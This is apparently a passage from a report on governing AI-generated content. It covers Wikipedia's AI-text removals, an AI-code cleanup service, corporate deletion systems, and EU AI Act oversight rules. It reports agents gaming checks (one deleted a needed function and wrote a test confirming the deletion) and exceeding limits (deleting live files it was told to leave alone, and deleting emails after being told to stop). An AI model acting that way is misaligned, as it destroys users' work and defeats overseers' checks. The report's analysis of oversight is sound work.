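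Moving the burden of proof also gives the checking to someone who cares about the subject. The historian wants an article on the botanist and can probably check it faster than a volunteer from the noticeboard. If nobody wants the article enough to check it, the encyclopedia may not lose much by deleting it. This argument is weaker for obscure subjects, where the only person who could judge the text may never learn that it existed.

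### The reasons editors give for suspecting AI

All these procedures require people to recognise AI writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, November 2026) examined the reasons editors give for identifying it. The study covers every "AI-generated" tag that editors placed on English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. The tag puts a warning banner on a page and leaves its text in place. Editors placed 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages and gave a reason for 6,046 of them, about half.

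Tags were placed by 797 editors, but three of them placed about 70%, so the figures mostly reflect the judgement of those three. The researchers sorted the editors' reasons into five groups: features of the text, its content, the author, a vague impression, and outside resources such as the list of signs or a detection program.

Over ten months the stated reasons became shorter and began to point elsewhere:

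| What the researchers measured | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that name a feature of the text | About 80% (December 2025) | Under 20% (September 2026) |
| Tags with a reason of four or more words | 63–78% (January–February) | 20–26% (August–September) |
| Tags whose reason is only a link | Almost none (before June) | 30–45% |
| Features named in a typical reason | 5 (January) | 2 (August) |

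At first, most links in the deletion reasons led to the list of signs of AI writing. From July, most led to the AI noticeboard, and 1,475 of the 1,801 reasons that cite the noticeboard contain nothing else. Morgenstern and colleagues worry that this makes a personal judgement look like an established fact.

Their concern is justified if the linked discussion is thin. But a link can be better evidence than a word such as "flowery", because it may lead to a detailed examination of the author's work. The timing suggests another explanation too. By June the presumptive removal guideline called for a link to such a discussion whenever editors removed text, and editors may have started doing the same for tags. Someone would need to read the linked discussions to judge how well they support the tags.

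Editors rely on a small common core of features when they suspect AI writing, but they keep finding new ones. The researchers fitted Heaps' law, *V* = *K* × *N*^*β*, where *V* is the number of different features that editors have named after *N* mentions, and *K* and *β* are constants. They found a *β* of 0.59, which means that doubling the number of mentions increases the number of different features by about 50%. Of the 467 features, 212 appear only once and together make up about 1% of all mentions.

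### Contradictory signs

For comparison, the researchers collected 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont. More than 90% of the students felt they could recognise AI text at least sometimes, but they disagreed about how. Some looked for flowery language and long sentences, while others looked for plain vocabulary and short sentences. Some took mistakes as a sign of AI, while others were suspicious of text without any. One student described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors.

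The students and the editors disagreed most clearly about opinion. The students thought AI writing was too neutral and unemotional, whereas the editors flagged text for being promotional or "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues explain the difference by noting that friends expect each other to care, while an encyclopedia's editors expect neutrality. Both groups tend to suspect AI when the writing doesn't suit its setting.

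This explanation fits the evidence well, and it means that Wikipedia's signs of AI writing may be misleading elsewhere. Enthusiasm is suspicious in an encyclopedia article but normal in a sales brochure, so a manager who used Wikipedia's list to judge a marketing team would probably accuse people of using AI when they had written the text themselves.

The technical traces that chatbots leave in text depend less on the setting. Editors point, for example, to links that end in "+1", similar to the "+2" and "+10" in Deloitte's footnotes. Other traces include codes from ChatGPT's citation system and formatting symbols that chatbots use but Wikipedia doesn't. These traces show that text passed through a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot wrote it or only corrected it.

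Publishing the signs of AI writing also helps people hide their use of AI. Humanizer, a free add-on for AI agents, uses Wikipedia's list as instructions for removing the signs from a text. In November 2026, it had more than 63,400 stars on GitHub, a measure of users' interest. Such a program may make an article look more human, but it leaves any false claims in place.

The study did not test whether editors were right about any page. It cites detection experiments in which untrained people often did little better than chance, although practice and favourable conditions can improve their results.

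### Wrongful removal and lost material

Presumptive removal will delete some sound articles even if everyone follows the guideline. In the invented example, about two in ten of the checked articles had no unsupported claims, so the 50 unchecked ones probably include around ten like them. Those will be restored only if someone asks.

Asking for reverted text to be restored is easier than asking for a deleted article, because reverted text stays in the article's public history. Deletion removes the whole article from public view, so someone who might want it restored has to request the text before judging whether it is worth saving. Administrators could make this easier by publishing a list of deleted titles with their references.

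The five-day notice gives limited protection. The article's author is the person most likely to defend it but, under the guideline's conditions, is usually blocked or inactive. Other editors may see the notice, but objecting properly to one article could take them 2.6 hours, and there may be 50 notices that week. The uninvolved administrator's check is a better safeguard because it can stop a removal that rests on a weak discussion or on an edit from before the AI use began, though it doesn't show whether the article is accurate.

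If editors at the noticeboard wrongly conclude that someone used AI, they may remove dozens of that person's articles based on a single discussion. Each removal will cite the same page, so a long list of removals may look like strong evidence against the author even though they all depend on one judgement.

Detection programs don't solve the problem, because they also flag articles written by people. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, used two such programs, each set to a false-positive rate of 1%, to estimate that AI had produced about 5% of some 3,000 new articles from August 2024. A program would therefore flag about 150 articles, and people could have written as many as 30 of them. That many errors are acceptable in an estimate of the total but not when accusing an individual. AI text is probably more common now, which would make a flag more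 reliable, but authors have also become better at disguising it.

Translation causes particular difficulty because the March ban permits it, but detection programs can mistake translated text for AI writing. In one test cited by Morgenstern and colleagues, 14 detection programs correctly classified 96% of texts that people had written in English, but only 76% of human-written texts that had been machine-translated into English. Editors who follow the translation guidance may therefore produce text that looks like a breach of the ban. They can protect themselves by naming the original article and the tool when they publish the translation.

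### Discouraged newcomers

New editors face a higher risk of losing an article than experienced ones. They have no record to earn others' trust, and they may not know that they can appeal. Someone whose first article is deleted within an hour could easily give up, especially if she wrote it herself. Being new can even count as evidence, since one of the reasons listed in the tagging data is "User Newcomer".

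Advice for blocked editors on Wikipedia warns that administrators are likely to reject an appeal that appears to be AI-written. This saves administrators from reading empty apologies, but it may make appealing harder for people who aren't confident in English. If they use a chatbot to express a genuine objection, administrators may not consider it.

Long experience doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on another website, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused over an article that was mostly their own work. They complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the foundation that runs the site, without success so far. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and nobody outside it seems to have checked the account.

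No study appears to have measured how many newcomers leave after such a deletion. Leaving AI text in place may also drive away the volunteers who check invented claims. The ban's supporters wanted to spare volunteers this work, but they also mentioned protecting people from unfair accusations.

Warning people before they publish may reduce the harm. Since 24 September 2026, one of Wikipedia's editing tools has by default shown a warning when someone pastes text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot. Newcomers therefore learn the rule before anyone accuses them of breaking it. The warning doesn't appear for text without this data, and people can presumably ignore it.

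Teaching people to check sources is another approach. Staff at the Wiki Education Foundation, which trains new contributors, spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to confirm that the citations were real (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*). The foundation later warned that AI-written text often doesn't match the sources it cites. In its training, it suggests using AI to find gaps in articles and possible sources, which leaves the reading and writing to the person.

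### Missing totals

No one seems to have published totals for how many AI-written articles Wikipedia has deleted, how many its editors have restored, or how many are waiting for a decision. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its editors, ran a headline in October about an increase in AI-related blocks.

The tags are only indirect evidence. Editors placed 2,717 of them in the 14 months before December 2025, about 194 a month, and 9,165 in the ten months after that, about 917 a month. The increase may come partly from more AI text and partly from more editors looking for it. The figures also don't show whether editors later deleted a tagged page, repaired it or left it unchanged.

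If every tagged page needed an administrator's decision, 917 pages a month would average only just over two for each of the 411 active administrators. But not all of them deal with AI text, and those who do have other work. Wikipedia's procedures could therefore suffer from oversight saturation without any sign of it in the overall numbers.

Administrators normally give a reason for each deletion in a public log, so a researcher could count how often they cite the AI rules and how many of those articles are later restored. If few returned, that would still be weak evidence that the deletions were right, because restoring an article takes hours and few people know which articles were deleted. A more informative test would be for administrators to recover a random sample of the deleted articles and check every source. The share that proved sound would show how much good work Wikipedia loses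 by deleting articles to save its volunteers' time.

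## Removing surplus AI-written code: the Slopfix service

Code is harder to remove than a Wikipedia article, because other parts of a program may depend on it. Since mid-2026 a team of three engineers called Slopfix has offered to shrink AI-written programs for $10,000 a week, with a fee that depends on how much code they delete.

Slopfix has competitors. Southern reports that demand for people to clean up AI work is rising on freelance marketplaces. 404 Media found freelancers and companies repairing "vibe coded" software, which people make by describing what they want to an AI system, but its reporter couldn't confirm that the "vibe coding cleanup specialists" advertising on LinkedIn earned any money from this work.

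### What Slopfix offers

Slopfix examines a client's program free of charge and declines the job if it doesn't expect to remove much. Otherwise, it agrees with the client on a target number of lines to remove. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Slopfix' software team charges $10,000 a week to delete AI-generated code bloat* (2026), the engineers begin by listing everything the program does, screen by screen and endpoint by endpoint (an endpoint is an address where other software can send the program requests). They then merge duplicate code and replace home-made functions with standard libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. They also use the list to check that the program still behaves as before.

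AI agents help find the duplicates, but the engineers decide what to cut. TechRadar's *This software team will charge you $10,000 a week* quotes Slopfix as saying that "the agent doesn't get a vote".

The client keeps the checklist and a set of rules to prevent surplus code from building up again. Some rules are instructions for the client's AI agents, which may not follow them. Others are automatic checks on every change, which are stronger because they can block changes that break a rule. Slopfix also promises to repair anything it has broken if the client reports the fault within two weeks.

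Slopfix gives the example of a 100,000-line program cut to 35,000 lines with the same functionality. This is the company's own claim, and no independent results seem to be public. *Debloating The AI-Grown Codebase*, a report by a developer named Saplin on his own media player, is the closest comparison. AI agents had written the app, and Saplin reports that he and an agent cut it from 19,772 lines to 13,509 in a weekend, a 31.7% reduction, with all 335 automated tests passing afterwards. That is about half the 65% reduction in Slopfix's example, but Slopfix can choose programs with more to remove.

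### Why surplus code costs money even when it works

Suppose a program calculates sales tax in five places, each with its own copy of the formula. If the tax rate changes and a developer updates only four of the copies, some customers will get incorrect invoices. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) lists such inconsistent fixes among the known problems with duplicated code, along with extra maintenance and the spread of faults from one copy to another.

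Code that never runs also costs money. Developers still have to understand it and maintain tests for it, as Uber explains in *Introducing Piranha*, which describes its tool for deleting such code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *DCE-LLM* that unused code can also mislead AI models that read it. At worst, somebody switches it on by accident. A trading firm reused an old software switch that still controlled obsolete code, and within 45 minutes this had triggered unintended trades that Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put at $460 million.

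AI agents add to the surplus partly because they read less of the existing code as they continue working on a program, and an agent that hasn't read a function is likely to write it again. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that, over a series of tasks on the same program, the share of relevant existing code that agents read fell from 83.6% on the first task to 35.4% on the fifth.

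Reviewers don't reliably stop surplus AI-written code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more redundant code than human developers, yet reviewers respond less negatively to the agents' pull requests. One likely reason is that a pull request shows only the changed lines, so a reviewer may not know that another file already contains the same function.

Tom's Hardware also cites the code-analysis company GitClear, which found that duplicated blocks of code had become 81% more common since 2023. Over a similar period, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 21% of changed lines to under 4%. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but these figures alone don't show that the tools caused the changes.

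### What payment by the line encourages

In the newsletter Normcore Tech, Boykis calls deleting code a thankless task that rarely counts towards promotion. Slopfix is paid to do it, in proportion to the share of the target it reaches. If the job in its example took one week at full price, the client paid about 15 cents for each of the 65,000 lines removed. If the team had removed only 39,000 lines, it would have earned $6,000.

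TechRadar reports that Slopfix charges $10,000 for reaching the target, so the team has no obvious reason to cut more code than that. It also has a reason to propose an easy target, since the full fee is the same. Before agreeing to a target, a client could ask a second engineer to estimate how much code could be removed.

A line count can also fall without the program getting any simpler. When Saplin gave his agent the goal of lowering the count, some of its early gains came from deleting comments, and it kept drifting towards easy cuts. He then required the agent to regularly sort its reductions into structural and easy ones, and to stop if the easy ones dominated. He also found that some of the most useful reorganisation barely changed the count, so a team paid per line removed would earn almost nothing for it.

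A client can limit these problems with acceptance tests, agreed before the work starts:

| How the count can fall | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| Deleting comments, or packing several lines into one | Format both versions identically and count only lines of code |
| Deleting tests | Exclude tests from the count and keep a copy that the team can't edit |
| Moving work into outside libraries | List each new library, with its maintainer and licence |
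| Dropping error handling or rarely used functions | Send the same past requests to both versions, including faulty ones, and compare the answers |

The tests should come from the client, because an agent may write tests that share its mistakes. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, put obsolete code back into 34 open-source programs to create 200 clean-up tasks, and then asked agents to remove it. One model, Kimi K3, deleted a function that the program still needed and wrote a test to confirm that the function was gone. Its test passed, but a test that the researchers had hidden from it failed. In 115 of 791 attempts across all seven models, or about one in seven, agents broke something that had worked. In 72 of those attempts they had also repaired something, so a successful repair doesn't show that the rest of the program still works.

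The two-week warranty doesn't replace these tests. If the team breaks a routine that runs only at the end of each quarter, the routine has about a 15% chance of running before the warranty ends. The client could hold back part of the fee until the program has been through a full reporting cycle.

The client would need 120 hours to review every deletion if the 65,000 lines arrived as 240 separate changes of about 270 lines each, and a careful review of each change took half an hour, as assumed for Amazon's senior engineers. That is a week's work for three reviewers, as many people as Slopfix employs. Requiring small changes is still worthwhile, because the client can then reverse one bad deletion and keep the rest.

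### Deletion as a standing task at Google, Meta and DoorDash

A single clean-up doesn't last if the firm keeps producing surplus code. Google and Meta had both made deletion a permanent, largely automatic task before AI agents became common.

Google's system starts from a map of which parts of its code use which others. If no program uses a library, the system proposes deleting it. Google also logs each run of its internal programs to find those that nobody uses. Automated tests run constantly, which would make the code they test appear to be in use. The system therefore treats a test and its library as a unit, and proposes deleting both if no live program uses the library. Engineers review the proposals and can add exceptions to a list. Norman (2023) reported more than 1,000 proposed deletions a week, and a total reduction of nearly 5% in Google's C++ code.

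Meta's system deleted more than 100 million lines of code in over 370,000 changes over five years, according to Meta (2023). It uses a similar map, but also searches all code for the name of each item it is about to delete, because a program can call code by name in ways that the map misses. This leaves some dead code in place, which Meta accepts because wrong deletions are worse. Some wrong deletions have still reached live systems. In a few languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to delete code without a person's approval.

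These methods look for unused code, so they would not do Slopfix's job. All five copies of the sales-tax formula are in use, so relying on the map would leave them all in place. Merging them requires judging that they do the same thing, or should.

Since then, firms have begun giving clean-up work to AI agents. The delivery company DoorDash uses them to remove old feature flags, switches that turn part of a program on or off. Once a feature is on for everyone, its switch and the code for the "off" position are surplus. DoorDash had 1,659 such flags in May 2026. A daily check opens a ticket for a flag's creator if nobody has changed the flag for 90 days and the code still refers to it. An agent then looks up the flag's current setting, and an engineer confirms it. A second agent removes the flag in an isolated copy of the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

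Chandratre and Datar, who work at DoorDash, examined 50 of these removals. Engineers accepted 31 at once and 14 after small revisions, at an average AI cost of $4.79. In the other five, the agents left some dead code, and engineers had to finish the removal. Chandratre and Datar saw no new faults in any of the 50. At that price, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 in AI charges, compared with at least 1,659 hours of work by hand, though engineers would still have to review each change. Google, Atlassian and Duolingo have described similar systems without publishing success rates.

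Agents did much worse in RepoClean, where the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the tasks. The difference is understandable, since DoorDash's agents are told which flag to remove and which setting to keep, while the agents in RepoClean had to find an average of 257 obsolete lines across 16 files without help. Slopfix's work seems closer to RepoClean in difficulty, but Slopfix's engineers can correct the agent.

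DoorDash's tickets also give each deletion an owner. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains that the replacement of an old system rarely finishes by itself, partly because people copy old code when they write new code. It recommends giving the job to a team with its own interest in removing the old system.

### An agent that erased 48,000 live files

In September 2026 a software developer reported on Reddit that an AI agent had erased about 48,000 of his working files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells his account, which nobody seems to have confirmed independently. He has since deleted the post.

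He had asked the agent to repair a collection of programs for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them to the live files and deleted everything it found.

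It deleted around 55,550 files in under two minutes, when only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The deletion also destroyed the versions stored in Git, the program that kept the files' history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but couldn't restore their contents. The developer had no remote backup.

The account is plausible, because scripts written by people have long made the same mistake of following a link into the wrong folder. The deletion ran at roughly 500 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it in time. Two simple measures would probably have prevented the loss. The first was read-only access to the originals, which the agent had permission to delete even though the developer had told it to leave them alone. The second was a trial run that only counted the files, which would have shown more than seven times as many as expected.

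Claude Code, the agent involved, can be set to ask permission before certain actions, but Fortune (2026) notes that some programmers let it do more without asking to save time. An agent can also pass a small test and then fail on real data. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent on a small practice inbox without trouble. When she gave it her real inbox, it deleted and archived hundreds of emails after she had told it to stop.

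### A safe order of deletion

These cases suggest an order of work in which every step before the last is reversible. It starts with a backup stored where the agent can't reach it. Somebody has to test the backup by restoring and opening a few files, since file names can still be listed after the contents are gone.

1. **Inventory.** List every item with its real location, and follow each link to see where it leads. An agent can do this with read-only access.
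2. **Owner.** Find a named person who can say whether anyone needs the item. If nobody can, it stays until a manager appoints someone.
3. **Dependency check.** Look for anything that uses the item, through a map of links, a log of recent use and a plain search for its name.
4. **Quarantine.** Move the item out of reach without erasing it. If something stops working, the check missed a dependency, and the owner can move the item back.
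5. **Waiting period.** Wait through at least one full cycle of use. DoorDash's 90 days may suit a software switch, but a year-end routine can go unused for eleven months.
6. **Erasure.** Delete only what is on the approved list, and have the program stop if the count exceeds the list. Keep a record of what went, when, and who agreed.

Quarantine is less important for code under version control, because a developer can roll back a deletion. For files in an ordinary folder, it may be the only chance to notice a mistake before a file is permanently deleted.

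### A shared folder of AI-written reports

The purchasing agent in the earlier examples writes 300 reports a quarter. After two years its shared folder holds 2,400 files, and staff searching for supplier spending find several versions of each figure. An invented inventory might look like this:

| Files | Number | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of another file | 700 | Quarantines the copies and keeps one original |
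| Drafts that nobody sent or cited | 900 | Quarantines them for 13 months, then erases them |
| Reports behind a decision | 500 | Keeps them, and marks faulty ones as withdrawn |
| Records that the law requires | 200 | Moves them to a restricted archive |
| Files without a known owner | 100 | Leaves them until somebody takes responsibility |

The dependency check resembles those used by Google and Meta. A program can search minutes, budgets and emails for each report's name, and look for spreadsheets that draw figures from it. The log of who opened a file is less reliable, because backup software and AI agents may open everything in the folder. Like Google's automated tests, these programs would make every report look used, so the firm should count only the times a person opened the file.

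Checking a sample of the drafts is sensible but doesn't replace the waiting period. If an analyst checks 100 of the 900 at random and finds none that the firm needs, the firm could still need about 3% of the other 800, or 24 drafts.

Many countries require firms to keep accounting, tax and employment records for several years. A firm may also have to preserve documents relevant to a lawsuit, even if it would normally delete them. Retention periods depend on the country and the kind of record, so a lawyer or records manager has to set them before anyone moves a file. These duties usually depend on what a document contains and how the firm used it, so they can apply to an AI-written report as easily as to any other.

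The firm may therefore have to keep a faulty report. If the dropped supplier sues, the report with the inflated totals is evidence of why the committee acted, and deleting it could look like concealment. The firm needs the version the committee received, even if a corrected one exists, but an agent told to remove outdated duplicates would probably delete the original.

The restricted archive resolves most of this conflict. The firm can mark the report as withdrawn, remove it from the shared folder and the agents' search, and give only the records manager and the lawyers access. Personal data is harder to handle because privacy law may require the firm to erase it once nobody needs it. In that case, the firm can keep the required record and remove only the unnecessary personal details. Anyone who later restores an old backup should first check the erasure record, or the deleted files will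 return to the shared folder.

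## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, unlike record-keeping laws, which cover a firm's reports regardless of who or what wrote them. The Act requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. The purchasing agent in the earlier examples almost certainly would not qualify as high-risk, but the same firm's recruitment software probably would.

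The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most of the office uses they cover, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Which office work counts as high-risk

High-risk office systems mostly come under Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system must also serve one of the purposes listed for its area. In employment, these include selecting applicants, evaluating staff and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Under essential services, they include assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not a company's.

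The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies some common uses:

| Use of AI | High-risk duties? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants by comparing CVs with a job description | Yes | Recruiters rely mainly on the scores |
| Allocating a law firm's cases by scoring its associates' behaviour | Yes | The scores affect working conditions and careers |
| Scheduling interviews | No | The task is purely logistical |
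| Acknowledging applications by email | No | The email doesn't affect who is selected |
| Checking job advertisements for discriminatory wording | No | The tool doesn't select anyone |

The tool in the first example counts as high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* likewise concludes from the Commission's 2026 consultation draft that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. Some tools in the listed areas are exempt because they have no such influence, but *High risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

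Most reports, programs and letters serve none of the listed purposes. Deloitte's review of the Australian welfare system would not have come under these rules in Europe, although an AI system that decided who received benefits could have. Annex III also includes tools intended to help judges research facts and law, so one sold to European courts for that purpose would generally be high-risk. A general chatbot that an intern uses without permission is harder to classify, because its maker may not have intended it for courts.

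Since 2 August 2026, a separate rule in Article 50 has required organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act sets no minimum for that review, so a publisher could try to avoid disclosure with a very quick read.

### The postponed dates

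The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

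Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December, and employers can keep using it, without meeting the high-risk requirements. Those requirements apply once the tool's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

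The amendment also softened a training duty that has applied since February 2025. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Article 14: what an overseer must be able to do

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. An employer that buys a ranking tool is a deployer. Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers to:

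- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene or stop it safely

A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a ranking tool could hide its scores until the recruiter has read the CV. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has considerable room to argue that a simpler design is enough.

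The requirement on automation bias is modest, because a provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and being aware of the bias doesn't remove it.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work. The rule does not cover recruitment, so a single recruiter may review an entire applicant pool.

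### Article 26: what employers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

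Article 26 does not specify how long a review should take or how many cases one person can handle. A regulator could reasonably interpret the "support" the Article requires to include enough time. Under that interpretation, an employer that gives a qualified, well-trained recruiter 30 seconds for each application would be breaking the law. But the Article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so the employer could dispute that interpretation.

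Deployers must keep the system-generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. Article 12 requires the logs to help trace how the system worked, but it requires them to identify the people who checked the results only for remote biometric identification. A ranking tool's log could therefore meet the requirement without showing who approved a rejection or what that person had read.

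### Article 20 and the outputs already on file

If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, *Article 20* requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to inform the deployers where applicable. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. None of these measures removes a score or report the system has already produced.

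Suppose a ranking tool treats career breaks as missing experience, and an employer uses it on 900 applicants between January and May. In June the provider finds the fault and supplies a corrected version. The employer may already have had to suspend the tool and notify the provider and the authorities, because Article 26 requires this when a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk. Neither Article expressly requires the employer to find the 900 old scores. They stay in the applicants' files, where a recruiter may use them for the next vacancy.

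Article 26 contains one deletion rule. If police use remote biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect, and a court or authority then refuses permission, the police must stop using it and delete the linked personal data. The article has no similar rule for faulty hiring scores, though the EU could have written one.

Data-protection law partly fills the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the amended AI Act leaves intact, requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. An applicant's score is personal data, so the employer can't wait for each applicant to complain. If it corrects or erases a score, it must normally also tell anyone it disclosed the score to.

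People may disagree about which scores are inaccurate. A score based on the wrong employment dates clearly is inaccurate, but an employer might defend a score from a badly designed tool as an opinion about the applicant's suitability. Discrimination law gives the employer another reason to reopen cases involving career breaks, which are more common among women, but it doesn't set out a procedure for finding old scores.

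None of this applies to the inflated totals in the purchasing report, because those totals describe companies' invoices, not people. A duty to correct them would have to come from a contract, accounting law or the firm's own rules.

An employer that decides to correct the 900 scores can use the tool's logs to list them, but it needs to start before the logs expire. If the provider finds the fault in September and the employer keeps logs for only six months, the January and February entries will already be gone. The employer should then reassess the applicants and mark the old scores as withdrawn, since deleting everything could break record-keeping rules.

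### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

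On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms and argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

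The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose protection, because the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

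The legally relevant decision may therefore remain automated even if a bank employee signs every refusal. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks applicants for an employer could be making automated decisions if recruiters almost always follow its ranking. However, the judgment concerned the company that produced the score, and the Court didn't specify how often a reviewer must disagree or how long a review must take. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities are more specific, requiring meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

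The Commission's hiring examples are also based on what happens in practice. In one, a tool flags applicants as high risk, and employers may exclude them before anyone opens their files, even though human review is formally part of the process. Under the AI Act, this influence on the decision makes the tool high-risk, so the oversight duties apply, while under the GDPR the employer may need a legal basis for making automated decisions at all.

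### Evidence that a recruiter could have disagreed

In a hypothetical case set in March 2028, an employer receives 240 applications for a job as a purchasing analyst. An AI tool scores each one out of 100, and a recruiter rejects an applicant who scored 41. Six months later, she asks whether anyone considered her application properly. The employer finds an entry with the recruiter's name, the date and the word "approved".

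An entry recording a person's decision proves only that somebody clicked a button. Phiri (2026) makes this point in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, using the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. She asks whether the organisation could later show what the doctor saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Her post opened a discussion on a European Commission website, but it isn't official guidance.

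For the rejected applicant, a useful provenance record would contain:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The score and explanation as they appeared on the recruiter's screen | What she knew when she decided |
| The CV, the tool's version and its settings | How the tool arrived at 41 |
| Her own rating, saved before the score appeared | Whether she had formed an opinion |
| When she opened the CV and when she decided | Whether she had time to read it |
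| Her permissions, and when the rejection went out | Whether she could still change the result |
| Her reason, in her own words | Which facts she relied on |

The recruiter's own rating is probably the best evidence. If she rated the applicant 70 before seeing the tool's rating of 41, the reason she gives should explain why she changed her mind. Without her initial rating, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the tool or merely deferred to it.

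The time of the rejection matters because the tool may have emailed applicants overnight, before the recruiter reviewed its choices. In that case she could not have changed anything. Royce Priem, another participant in the discussion, points out that the employer has to record such facts as they happen, because it can't reconstruct them later.

The employer should also examine all 240 decisions together, checking how long they took and how often the recruiter disagreed with the tool's scores. If she finished in two hours, she spent an average of 30 seconds on each application. At six minutes each, the work would have taken three working days. If a careful recruiter would disagree with one score in 20, the chance that she would accept 60 in a row is about 5%, and the chance that she would accept all 240 is practically zero. If she never disagreed, the employer should find out why. The tool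 may be unusually good, which the employer could test by planting some wrong scores.

These records contain personal data about applicants and could be used to monitor recruiters closely, so the employer needs to justify how long it keeps them and limit who can see them. Six months, the minimum for logs, would be too short here because the applicant's question might arrive after the records have been deleted.

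Remy Wehrung suggests in the same discussion that software can capture much of the record automatically. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that software can confirm a review took place but can't supply reasons nobody recorded. An AI-written reason added afterwards would make the record look more complete but wouldn't help the applicant understand the recruiter's thinking.

Many firms may be unprepared for such questions. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner describes repeatedly finding gaps in deployers' evidence and a belief that compliance is the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience with clients. The belief is understandable, since Article 14 puts most of the design work on the provider.

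### Whether people can provide the oversight the law expects

Critics argue that the Act relies on a check people can't perform well. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Reviewers are prone to automation bias, and they often can't see how a system arrived at a result. A formal review can even make things worse if an organisation uses it to justify a system it would otherwise have rejected.

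Oversight saturation adds to the difficulty. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models how soon a growing workload leads to it. If the workload grows by a fraction *g* each year and reviewers' capacity stays fixed, it exceeds capacity after

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years,

where *s* is current capacity divided by current workload.

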